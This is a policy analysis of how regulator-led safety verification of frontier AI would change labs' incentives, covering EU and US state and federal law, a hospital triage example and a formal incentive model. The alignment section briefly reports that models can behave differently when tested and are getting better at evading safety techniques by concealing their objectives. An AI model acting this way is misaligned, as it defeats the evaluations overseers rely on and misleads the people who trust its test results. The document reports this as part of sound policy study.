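# How shifting safety verification from deployers to regulators changes frontier AI labs' incentives

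## Who builds, deploys and checks frontier AI, and what can move a lab to make it safer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products that run on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at performance no more than a year behind the state of the art. Companies that train these models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, are called developers or, informally, labs. A deployer is a business or public body that uses such a model in its own product or service.

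Safety verification means testing or auditing a model, or the lab's safety practices, to find out whether they meet a stated requirement. Labs test their own models before release, and deployers may run checks before they buy. Outside assessors work mostly from public information, or under private contracts that let the lab heavily influence what they examine and publish. Several proposals would give the task to a regulator, or to private bodies that the government licenses. One is *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill whose text was posted by Rep. Trahan's office. Under it, licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would judge whether the largest developers do enough against catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

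Once a competent body has tested a model, a legislature may see little point in making every deployer test it again, and may exempt them. It is unclear whether labs would then put more or less effort into safety. That depends first on what each party that builds, deploys or checks the model can see and change.

### One model, from the lab to the customer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The lab that trains the underlying model chooses the data and which behaviour to reward or discourage, runs its own tests, decides when to release the model, and sells access to it. The lab can inspect the model's internals and knows which failures its tests found, but it does not know an agency's cancellation terms or what that agency's customers will ask.

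The agency knows both. It can write the chatbot's instructions, put filters around it, train it further on private data, or keep it away from legal questions. But the agency cannot inspect or redo the lab's training. A cloud company often hosts the model and so sits between the agency and the lab. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a similar customer-service chain, in which each party can generally see and control only the part it manages.

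A customer asks about cancelling a booking and gets confident, wrong legal advice. She sees only that one answer. Users understand their own purposes better than anyone else in the chain, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, but they may not know about failure modes that someone earlier in the chain has already identified. She can complain, claim compensation or book elsewhere.

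The regulator starts with less information than any of them. A legislature can give it the power to compel access, which it lacks on its own. For instance, the US Federal Trade Commission has served an investigative demand on Anthropic, according to the company's share-offering prospectus (reported by Sellers, 2026, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Even with access, a regulator may not understand what it finds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for binding rules but concedes the old objection that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs well.

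Labs are better placed than deployers to fix some faults. A flaw in one model update can spread to many products built on that model, according to *AI Supply Chains* (2025). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a lab can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than dozens of deployers with overlapping safeguards. In Tsoy's account, the lab's safety training benefits every agency, while an agency's own training benefits only that agency. But the agency's data fit its task better. A central test of the bare model will therefore catch faults that all deployers share but tend to miss those that arise from one agency's booking terms.

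*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would make each party responsible for the risks it has the information or capability to act on, or where it has substantially more of either than the other parties. This is a sensible way to assign tasks, but it doesn't settle who is liable when a task isn't done.

### Testing, paying and refusing

The phrase "the burden of safety" conflates the duty to test a model, the obligation to pay for harm, and the power to refuse or stop a model. A law can shift any one of these without shifting the others.

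A regulator can fine a lab for skipping a required evaluation even if nobody was harmed. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm after it has happened, and a court can impose it on a company that no law required to evaluate anything. The European Union puts testing duties and liability in separate laws. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the AI Act assigns duties to the participants in the chain, while the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective software and components strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Contracts can then shift the cost to another party. Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, and Sellers notes that they have no cap.

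The lab can hold a model back, the agency can decline to buy it or switch it off, and a government can block its release if the law allows. Amodei's proposal for US legislation lists the government's blocking power separately from the testing requirement. A qualified third party would have to test large models for four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could then block a model based on the findings. A legislature might well adopt the testing without the blocking power, and then nobody would have to act on the tester's report.

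Buyers also refuse models for reasons unrelated to safety tests. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Here a large customer left because the lab insisted on a restriction, so customer power does not always push labs towards caution.

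In the travel agency example, the incentives depend on which of these a law moves. If the law only excuses the agency from testing, the agency still pays when the chatbot misleads someone, and it can still switch to another lab. It therefore still has a reason to care which model makes the fewest errors, though it may lose the staff who could find out. If the law also bars claims against the agency whenever the model has passed the official test, the customer bears the loss from a bad answer, and the agency has little reason to pay extra for a model that does better than pass. If the law instead redirects the customer's claim to the lab, the agency has less reason to care about errors and the lab has more. And if the regulator can veto a release, the lab would lose every customer at once by failing, which gives it a strong reason to reach the pass mark but not, by itself, a reason to exceed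 it.

Moving an obligation to a party that cannot act on it achieves little. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, and warns that this can undermine risk management when those responsible for a risk lack practical control over it.

### Alignment work and why outsiders can hardly see it

Alignment work is research, training and testing that aims to make a model reliably do what its developers and users intend. Tsoy names some standard techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers and the lab trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In adversarial training, the lab provokes bad behaviour and then trains the model out of it. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on examples of good answers. A lab might use any of these to stop the chatbot from posing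 as a lawyer.

The term "safety" also covers paperwork, such as writing and publishing a safety policy, and filtering against misuse. Both are easy to mistake for alignment work. A lab that expects a test on cyberattacks can add a second program to block suspicious requests without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues list intentional misuse and unintended behaviour as separate risks for an auditor to examine, and the latter includes harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal. The distinction is not always clear, since training a model to refuse criminal requests does change the model. Still, if a law rewards "safety" without saying which kind, labs may respond mostly with filters and documents.

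Outsiders struggle to check labs partly because many of the relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take an expert to interpret. Published results seldom reveal the exact conditions of an evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues observe that an outsider cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They want auditors to see model internals, training processes and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. But only the highest of their four assurance levels lets an auditor rule out material deception by the lab, and in January 2026 they judged that neither of the top two levels was yet feasible.

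The rest of the difficulty lies in the models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in real use, according to the CADE project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that models can alter their behaviour according to context, which complicates testing. A good score may therefore mean that a model is well aligned, or only that it behaves well when tested. The labs face this problem too. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline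 as a result" (quoted by Nolan).

### What can make a lab do it

Alignment work uses money, staff and computing power that a lab could spend on making its models more capable, so the lab needs an incentive to do it.

Legal requirements put the most direct pressure on labs. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and an evaluation of each frontier model's capabilities and risks, according to Anthropic's policy paper *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Such rules require a lab to disclose what it does but do not in themselves require it to improve the model.

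Expected liability is the sum a lab can expect to pay in claims, roughly the chance that someone sues and wins multiplied by the award. It is lower if the lab can say that the deployer caused the harm. Tsoy's main model assumes that the lab pays nothing for accidents because it does not fully control what deployers do with its product. The courts have not settled the matter. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* as a test of how existing law applies to a lab whose models cause harm.

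Customers can pay for safety. The travel agencies' reputations suffer when their chatbot misbehaves, so they should be willing to pay the lab for further training. Tsoy finds that the lab may still invest too little, because the fees it can negotiate give it only part of the value it creates. His result covers everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. Customers must also be able to tell which models are safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that commentators commonly think business customers find this extremely difficult, because the systems are complex and change quickly. Labs still advertise their safety measures, which *Operational Agency* (2026) takes as a sign that safety is becoming a selling point.

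Labs have a reputation to protect with the public, the press and governments as well as with buyers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates the labs publicly, and it called on Anthropic to reverse what it described as a walk-back of commitments to pause development. The rating makes such a retreat visible, but it did not prevent this one. Labs also partly share a reputation. If customers can judge the industry as a whole more easily than any one product, rivals share the credit for a lab's care and the blame for its carelessness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this can reduce care below the efficient level.

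Insurers could charge careful labs less. *Operational Agency* expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did, where policies came to require and reward specific security controls. In 2026, however, the market has been moving the other way. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, found that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposed government measures to build up a market. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

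Finally, the convictions of a lab's staff can influence what it does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that when they told the companies they had turned down, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. He has a stake in this account and gives no figures, but it is plausible that recruits have this influence where skilled staff are scarce. Their influence weakens when acting on a conviction means falling behind competitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

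Relieving deployers of testing would affect some of these forces more than others. Three of them depend on the travel agency: willingness to pay, any claims the agency would pass back to the lab, and whatever part of the lab's reputation rests on buyers who look closely. Staff convictions and the lab's own legal duties do not depend on the agency.

### Two expectations about an official test

On one view, an official test strengthens a lab's incentive to make its models safer. Most deployers lack both the expertise and the access to judge a frontier model, so their checks are scattered, repetitive and easy to satisfy. A lab that does good alignment work cannot prove it to these customers, and so cannot charge for it. A skilled tester with access to the lab's internal records could show buyers that the work is good. Buyers can then choose the better lab, and the worse lab has to improve or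 lose its market. Brundage and colleagues hold that rigorous outside audits would improve safety and let organisations adopt frontier AI with more confidence. The argument depends on the test covering alignment, and it is strongest if the result gives buyers more detail than a pass.

The shift could instead weaken labs' safety incentives, because some deployers do check models. A company that must answer for a model questions the lab, writes conditions into the contract and sometimes refuses to buy. If it no longer has to test the model, it may accept the regulator's approval as sufficient, dismiss its evaluators and choose on price and capability. The lab would then earn nothing from safety beyond the baseline, the minimum that the regulator requires, and a lab under commercial pressure would drop it.

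*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows in a formal model that a lab can put less effort into safety when a weak minimum standard binds only deployers, because the deployers will make up the shortfall. This is the closest published work to the worry about official testing, but its model places a requirement on deployers, whereas the worry is about relieving them of one. The model still supports the premise that a lab adjusts its own effort to what it expects deployers to do. Tsoy, with different assumptions about competition and costs, finds no such backfiring.

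The effect of the shift depends largely on what deployers were doing before the law changed. A small travel agency that never tested anything loses nothing when the regulator takes over, and it gains a competent assessment. A bank with its own evaluation team, however, may have been the only customer demanding more than the minimum from the lab. If so, the agency was benefiting from that demand without doing any testing itself, because both buy the same model.

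## Finding out who must test, who pays and who can refuse a model under present law

Deployers' checks today depend partly on what the law requires of them, so anyone who proposes to excuse them from testing should identify which duty the proposal would remove. As of December 2026, deployers have few such duties. Most of the new AI statutes put their duties on labs, and Colorado, which had put heavy duties on deployers, has rewritten its law.

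### Mapping the duties

A useful map of the law lists each duty on its own line, with who owes it, what that party must do, which harm it concerns and when it starts to apply. Each line should name the exact task, because testing a model, testing a finished product, reading a supplier's documents and monitoring a product in use are different jobs. The map should also show who compensates an injured person, who pays a fine to the state, and who can keep the model off the market or switch it off.

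Drafters are most likely to go wrong on which harm a test covers and when a duty starts. A lab may test whether its model helps people build biological weapons, while a hospital checks whether the same model overlooks heart attacks. The lab's test cannot replace the hospital's, even if both count as "safety testing". A duty that starts in 2027 affects a purchase in 2026 only if the buyer prepares for it early.

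### The EU divides the work between lab, vendor and user

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the lab is the provider of a general-purpose model. A vendor that builds a product on that model is the provider of an AI system, and the organisation that uses the product under its own authority is the deployer.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires labs to document how they trained and tested a model and to tell vendors what it can and cannot do. Labs must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The lab must evaluate such a model, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, though models already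 on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

In general the lab does this testing itself, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the lab to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Vendors can also complain to the Commission's AI Office if a lab breaks the rules, for instance by withholding information the vendors need.

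The Commission may evaluate a model if the lab's documents leave its compliance in doubt, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. It does not test every model before sale, so a buyer cannot assume that any official has examined a model on the European market.

Article 26 applies only to deployers of high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes the act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and systems that form part of certain regulated products. The deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

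Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes whom the system will affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an assessment the vendor already made.

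Neither article requires the deployer to test the underlying model. The AI Act instead requires the vendor to run a risk-management process, check accuracy and robustness, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. Deployers therefore have no model-testing duty under the act from which a proposal to "relieve European deployers of model testing" could free them. Such a proposal could, however, remove their duties to supervise the system and to think about the people it affects, which a laboratory test does not replace.

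Under Article 25, however, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital that uses a general office chatbot to triage emergency patients has changed the chatbot's purpose in this way and takes on the vendor's testing duties. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The threshold for becoming the provider of the *model* is much higher. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set it at modifying the model with roughly a third of the computing power used to train it originally, far more than ordinary fine-tuning on hospital records would use.

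The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 25 to 27. Their start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The package left the labs' duties under Articles 53 and 55 in place. The Commission had also proposed replacing the duty of providers and deployers to make their staff literate in AI with a task for governments, but that duty never involved testing a model.

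From August 2026 until at least December 2027, a European regulator can examine the labs' models while the deployers' duties are on hold. This is the closest any of these regimes comes to combining official verification with relief for deployers. It is still a poor experiment, because the deployers' duties had never taken effect, so the pause lifted no existing requirement, and careful buyers may already be preparing for 2027.

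### American states regulate labs, and Colorado has retreated on deployers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must notify the state's emergency office of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act does not require an outside audit, give the state a veto over releases or put any duty on deployers.

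New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. The version the legislature first passed also barred labs from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban came closest to a legal power to refuse a model, but the amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed it and kept the disclosure rules.

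Illinois took up the subject in 2026, and its frontier safety bill, SB 315, passed shortly before the first federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 315 also regulates large developers, but it adds a yearly outside audit to the kind of framework California requires. An auditor who checks whether a lab follows its own framework can catch violations, but that check does not show whether the framework is good enough.

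This pattern fits the finding in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the more demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. If that is right, the state acts mainly make voluntary commitments enforceable. This has some value because it stops a lab from quietly abandoning its framework, but it gives the lab little reason to write a stricter one.

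Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, put duties on deployers. It addressed discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care, and covered ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme, assess each high-risk system every year, and offer an appeal after an adverse decision. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the assessment on certain conditions, one of which was that they passed on any assessment the developer had made. This exemption shifted checking from small deployers to developers, who assessed their own systems without an official test.

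Colorado's original act never took effect. The legislature delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new act drops the general duty of care, the risk-management programme and the yearly assessments by deployers, and it does not assign those assessments to a regulator or a licensed verifier. Deployers must still tell people that they use automated decision-making, explain adverse outcomes, and give people a way to correct their data and ask for human review. Developers must supply documentation.

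### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Congress has not enacted a comparable federal law. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925), which would introduce licensed verification organisations (IVOs). It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The financial thresholds count a developer's revenue and spending, including those of its affiliates, over the preceding 36 months.

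| Tier | Threshold | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, with its risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
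| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

In the yearly audit, the auditor checks whether the lab has substantially complied with its own framework and examines its internal controls, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the lab's governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate. The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A very useful model could therefore pass with more remaining risk than a less useful one.

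At least every six months, an IVO must report simultaneously to the lab and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The lab then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must send the Under Secretary its own account, with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to issue a supplement. The assessment also covers models that the lab uses only internally, which deployers could not have tested because they can't buy them.

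The verification covers the lab's safety practices more than any single model. Applicants for an IVO licence must explain which benchmarks and methods they will use, and the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements, but the bill does not prescribe a test or a score. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, considers this its main strength because fixed technical criteria would soon go out of date. The drawback for a buyer is that two IVOs may mean somewhat different things by "adequate" in their reports.

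The bill also does not require a lab to obtain approval before release. A lab faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, if it fails to hire an IVO, denies the IVO access, misses a report or misrepresents its response. Receiving a bad assessment is not a listed violation. As the text stands, a lab that receives an unfavourable opinion and reports it properly can keep selling the model unless the government issues an emergency order. The Under Secretary's regulations may specify when corrective action is mandatory, which could close this gap later.

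The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The lab normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, and can ask for a hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Courts in Washington, D.C. can review it. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order risks up to ten years in prison. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary may decide not to act.

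The thresholds leave gaps. King notes that a lab with little revenue could spend far more than $10 billion and stay out of the top tier, so he would let either spending or revenue alone trigger the duty. He also objects that the Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a lab reaches the same capability with computing below the threshold, the law does not cover its model, though the model is no safer. California's computing threshold has the same weakness, since it also measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do.

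The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing catastrophic-risk rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state laws on model development more broadly. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that broader preemption.

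The bill would add verification of labs without removing deployers' existing duties or the states' power over them. It expressly preserves state laws on the use and deployment of AI, including consumer protection, civil rights, contract and privacy law, as long as they do not impose duties on developers about how to build, test or release models. It also preserves generally applicable laws and the states' rules for their own purchases of AI. It gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits but contains no liability shield for labs. A state could still require hospitals to test every AI product they buy, and an injured patient could still sue.

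### Where the federal proposals stand

The House bill has six sponsors from both parties. As of its last update in September, LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees, both on 23 July 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Subramanyam also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

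Senate negotiators have considered a different approach, a duty of care that would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Three days later, Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that, under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The government could also block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court, and states could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

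That would involve the state more directly than the FRONTIER Act does, because government auditors could test products themselves, a task the FRONTIER Act gives mainly to private auditors and IVOs. But important details remain open, including what counts as reasonable. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that nobody had published a text. Without one, it is impossible to say whether the duty of care would let injured people sue or only let the government enforce it.

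By the end of September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October the committee's senior Democrat presented a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. President Trump had already said that existing powers were adequate, which Rozen took as an indication that he would not sign new rules. A company that buys AI in December 2026 should base its plans on the state laws and treat both federal proposals as possibilities.

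### A hospital buys a triage assistant

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that helps nurses decide which emergency patients to see first. A vendor built it on a frontier model from one of the largest labs. The assistant ranks a man with an unusual heart attack as non-urgent, the nurse accepts the ranking, and he suffers lasting damage. The table covers the case where the hospital serves the public, uses the product as the vendor intended and is in the jurisdiction named.

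| Regime | Who must test or assess | Who compensates the patient | Who can refuse or stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, December 2026 | The lab, for systemic risks; the act's duties on the vendor and the hospital have not started | The hospital if it was at fault under national law; the vendor, and possibly the lab, under product liability law | Lab, vendor and hospital by choice; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
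| EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | The lab as before; the vendor tests the assistant; the hospital assesses its effect on rights and monitors its use | As above | As above; the hospital must suspend a risky assistant, and national authorities can withdraw it |
| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act from January 2027 | The lab, for catastrophic risks | The hospital or the vendor under state injury law; the lab's position is unsettled | Lab, vendor and hospital by choice; neither act lets the state veto a release |
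| Illinois SB 315 | The lab, for catastrophic risks, with an outside audit | As in California | As in California |
| Colorado SB 26-189 from January 2027 | Nobody has to run a yearly assessment; the developer supplies documents, and the hospital informs patients and offers human review where the act covers the decision | As in California | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | The lab; an auditor every year; an IVO at least every six months; all for catastrophic risks | State injury law, as before | As in California, plus the Commerce Secretary if catastrophic risk is imminent |
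| Senate draft, if enacted as reported | The lab must show reasonable precautions; government auditors may test | Undecided | As in California, plus the federal government, subject to the courts |

The table covers only AI statutes. Medical device law may also require the vendor to test the assistant in any of these places. If the assistant is high-risk because it is a medical device, the AI Act's duties start in August 2028 instead of December 2027. The EU's revised product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An assistant that reaches the market by that date falls under the older directive, which is less clear about whether software counts as a product.

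None of the frontier laws would have caught this error. The FRONTIER Act limits "catastrophic risk" to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single incident that involves weapons assistance, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control. One misjudged patient is far below that threshold, and even a thousand in different hospitals would probably not count as a single incident. An IVO could therefore approve everything the lab does without learning how well the model recognises a heart attack.

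That task falls to the vendor and the hospital, though US AI statutes do not require either to do it. If the hospital tests the assistant, it does so because it fears a malpractice claim, because its insurer or a medical regulator insists, or because its doctors would not otherwise trust the product. If a legislature exempted the hospital because an IVO had already assessed the lab, the vendor could be the only party left to check triage accuracy. A drafter can avoid this by limiting any exemption to the harms that the official assessment examined.

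The right to refuse is also weaker in practice than the table suggests. The hospital can decline to buy, but its contract is with the vendor, not the lab, and it may not learn that the vendor has switched models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the hospital could read the published summary of the IVO's report if it knew which lab to look up. An emergency order against the lab could also cut off the assistant at once. The Secretary could spare hospitals by limiting the order to particular users or purposes, but is not required to. The purchase contract should name the model the assistant runs on, require the vendor to notify the hospital of any change, and set out what happens if the model becomes unavailable.

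### Which laws relieve deployers

Colorado's rewrite gives deployers the clearest relief, because it cancelled assessments they would have had to make every year. The Digital Omnibus relieves them only temporarily. Neither is a clear example of moving verification to a regulator. Colorado has no official test to replace the deployers' assessments, and the EU postponed deployers' duties regardless of whether the Commission had examined any models.

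SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, the FRONTIER Act and, as reported, the Senate draft only add checks on labs. Where the FRONTIER Act displaced a state law, it would replace one check with another, not always in the lab's favour. For example, a developer with $100 million in annual revenue and several billion dollars in spending is exempt from California's heavier duties but would fall into the federal bill's middle tier.

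Two legislatures acting separately could still relieve deployers of their checks. Congress might pass the FRONTIER Act and leave deployers alone. A state could then use the power the act preserves to exempt its hospitals and banks from their own checks, on the ground that a federally licensed body now examines the labs. Each law would look reasonable by itself, but together they would complete the shift of verification from deployers to regulators, possibly without either legislature having asked how the labs would respond. The federal definition of catastrophic risk is relevant to judging such a state exemption because it covers almost none of what a hospital or a bank would have been checking for.

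## Working out what a lab gains from safety when the deployer's duties change

A legislature can estimate how labs would respond to a legal requirement before passing it, for example by modeling what a lab and its customers earn and working out which choices would be most profitable under the requirement. Laufer and colleagues have built such a model, and so has Tsoy. In both, the law sets a floor, a minimum level of safety that a firm must reach to sell anything. The models differ on whether a floor for deployers can lead the lab to do less on safety. The difference matters to anyone drafting a law because it depends largely on how labs get paid.

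### One lab and one deployer that share revenue

Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software for summarising doctors' notes on top of a lab's model, in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* The formal model has the lab and such a company act in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the lab, the deployer or both.
2. The two firms settle how they will split the revenue.
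3. The lab brings the model to a safety level g, or stays out.
4. The deployer brings the finished product to a level s, which cannot be lower than g, or stays out.
5. The product earns revenue and the firms divide it.

If either firm stays out, both earn nothing. In the simplest version customers pay r for each unit of final safety and the lab keeps a share δ of that revenue. The cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount, so each further step costs more than the last:

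Lab's payoff = δrs − c₀g²

Deployer's payoff = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. The deployer pays only for the safety it adds to the lab's work.

The deployer moves last, so its choice comes first in the calculation. With no rule it adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁ to whatever the lab supplied, because any further unit would cost more than the deployer's share of the extra revenue. A floor θ on the finished product changes its best response to

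s = max(θ, g + (1 − δ)r/2c₁)

This holds as long as the deployer can comply without making a loss, which requires g ≥ θ − √((1 − δ)rθ/c₁). Otherwise the deployer stays out.

The lab anticipates all this and chooses the more profitable of two levels, or stays out if neither is profitable. The first is g = δr/2c₀, which it would choose with no rule. The second is the lowest level that meets any floor set for the lab and keeps the deployer in business.

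In this example, r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the two firms split the revenue equally. With no rule, the lab invests 0.25 and the deployer adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator then requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, which the product already exceeds. If the lab drops its own safety effort to zero, the deployer will do all the work, because it still earns 0.0049 by complying and nothing by leaving. The lab's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves its whole safety cost of 0.0625, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was with no rule, an outcome Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

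The lab cuts its effort because, under the floor, that effort no longer raises its income. Without the floor, an extra unit of safety from the lab raises the final level by one unit, and the lab receives half the added revenue. Once the floor fixes the final level, the lab's work only lowers the deployer's costs, and the lab gets nothing for that. Laufer compares this to a rule that requires restaurants, but not their suppliers, to inspect every ingredient. The suppliers may then relax their own checks.

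With these numbers, any deployer floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the final product less safe than it would be with no rule, by a quarter at the bottom of that range. Floors above 0.5 make the product safer, but the lab's own contribution stays below 0.25 until the floor reaches about 0.93. A drafter who wants more alignment work from labs therefore can't judge a deployer rule by the safety of finished products alone.

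| Rule | Lab's effort | Final safety | Lab's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Lab must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

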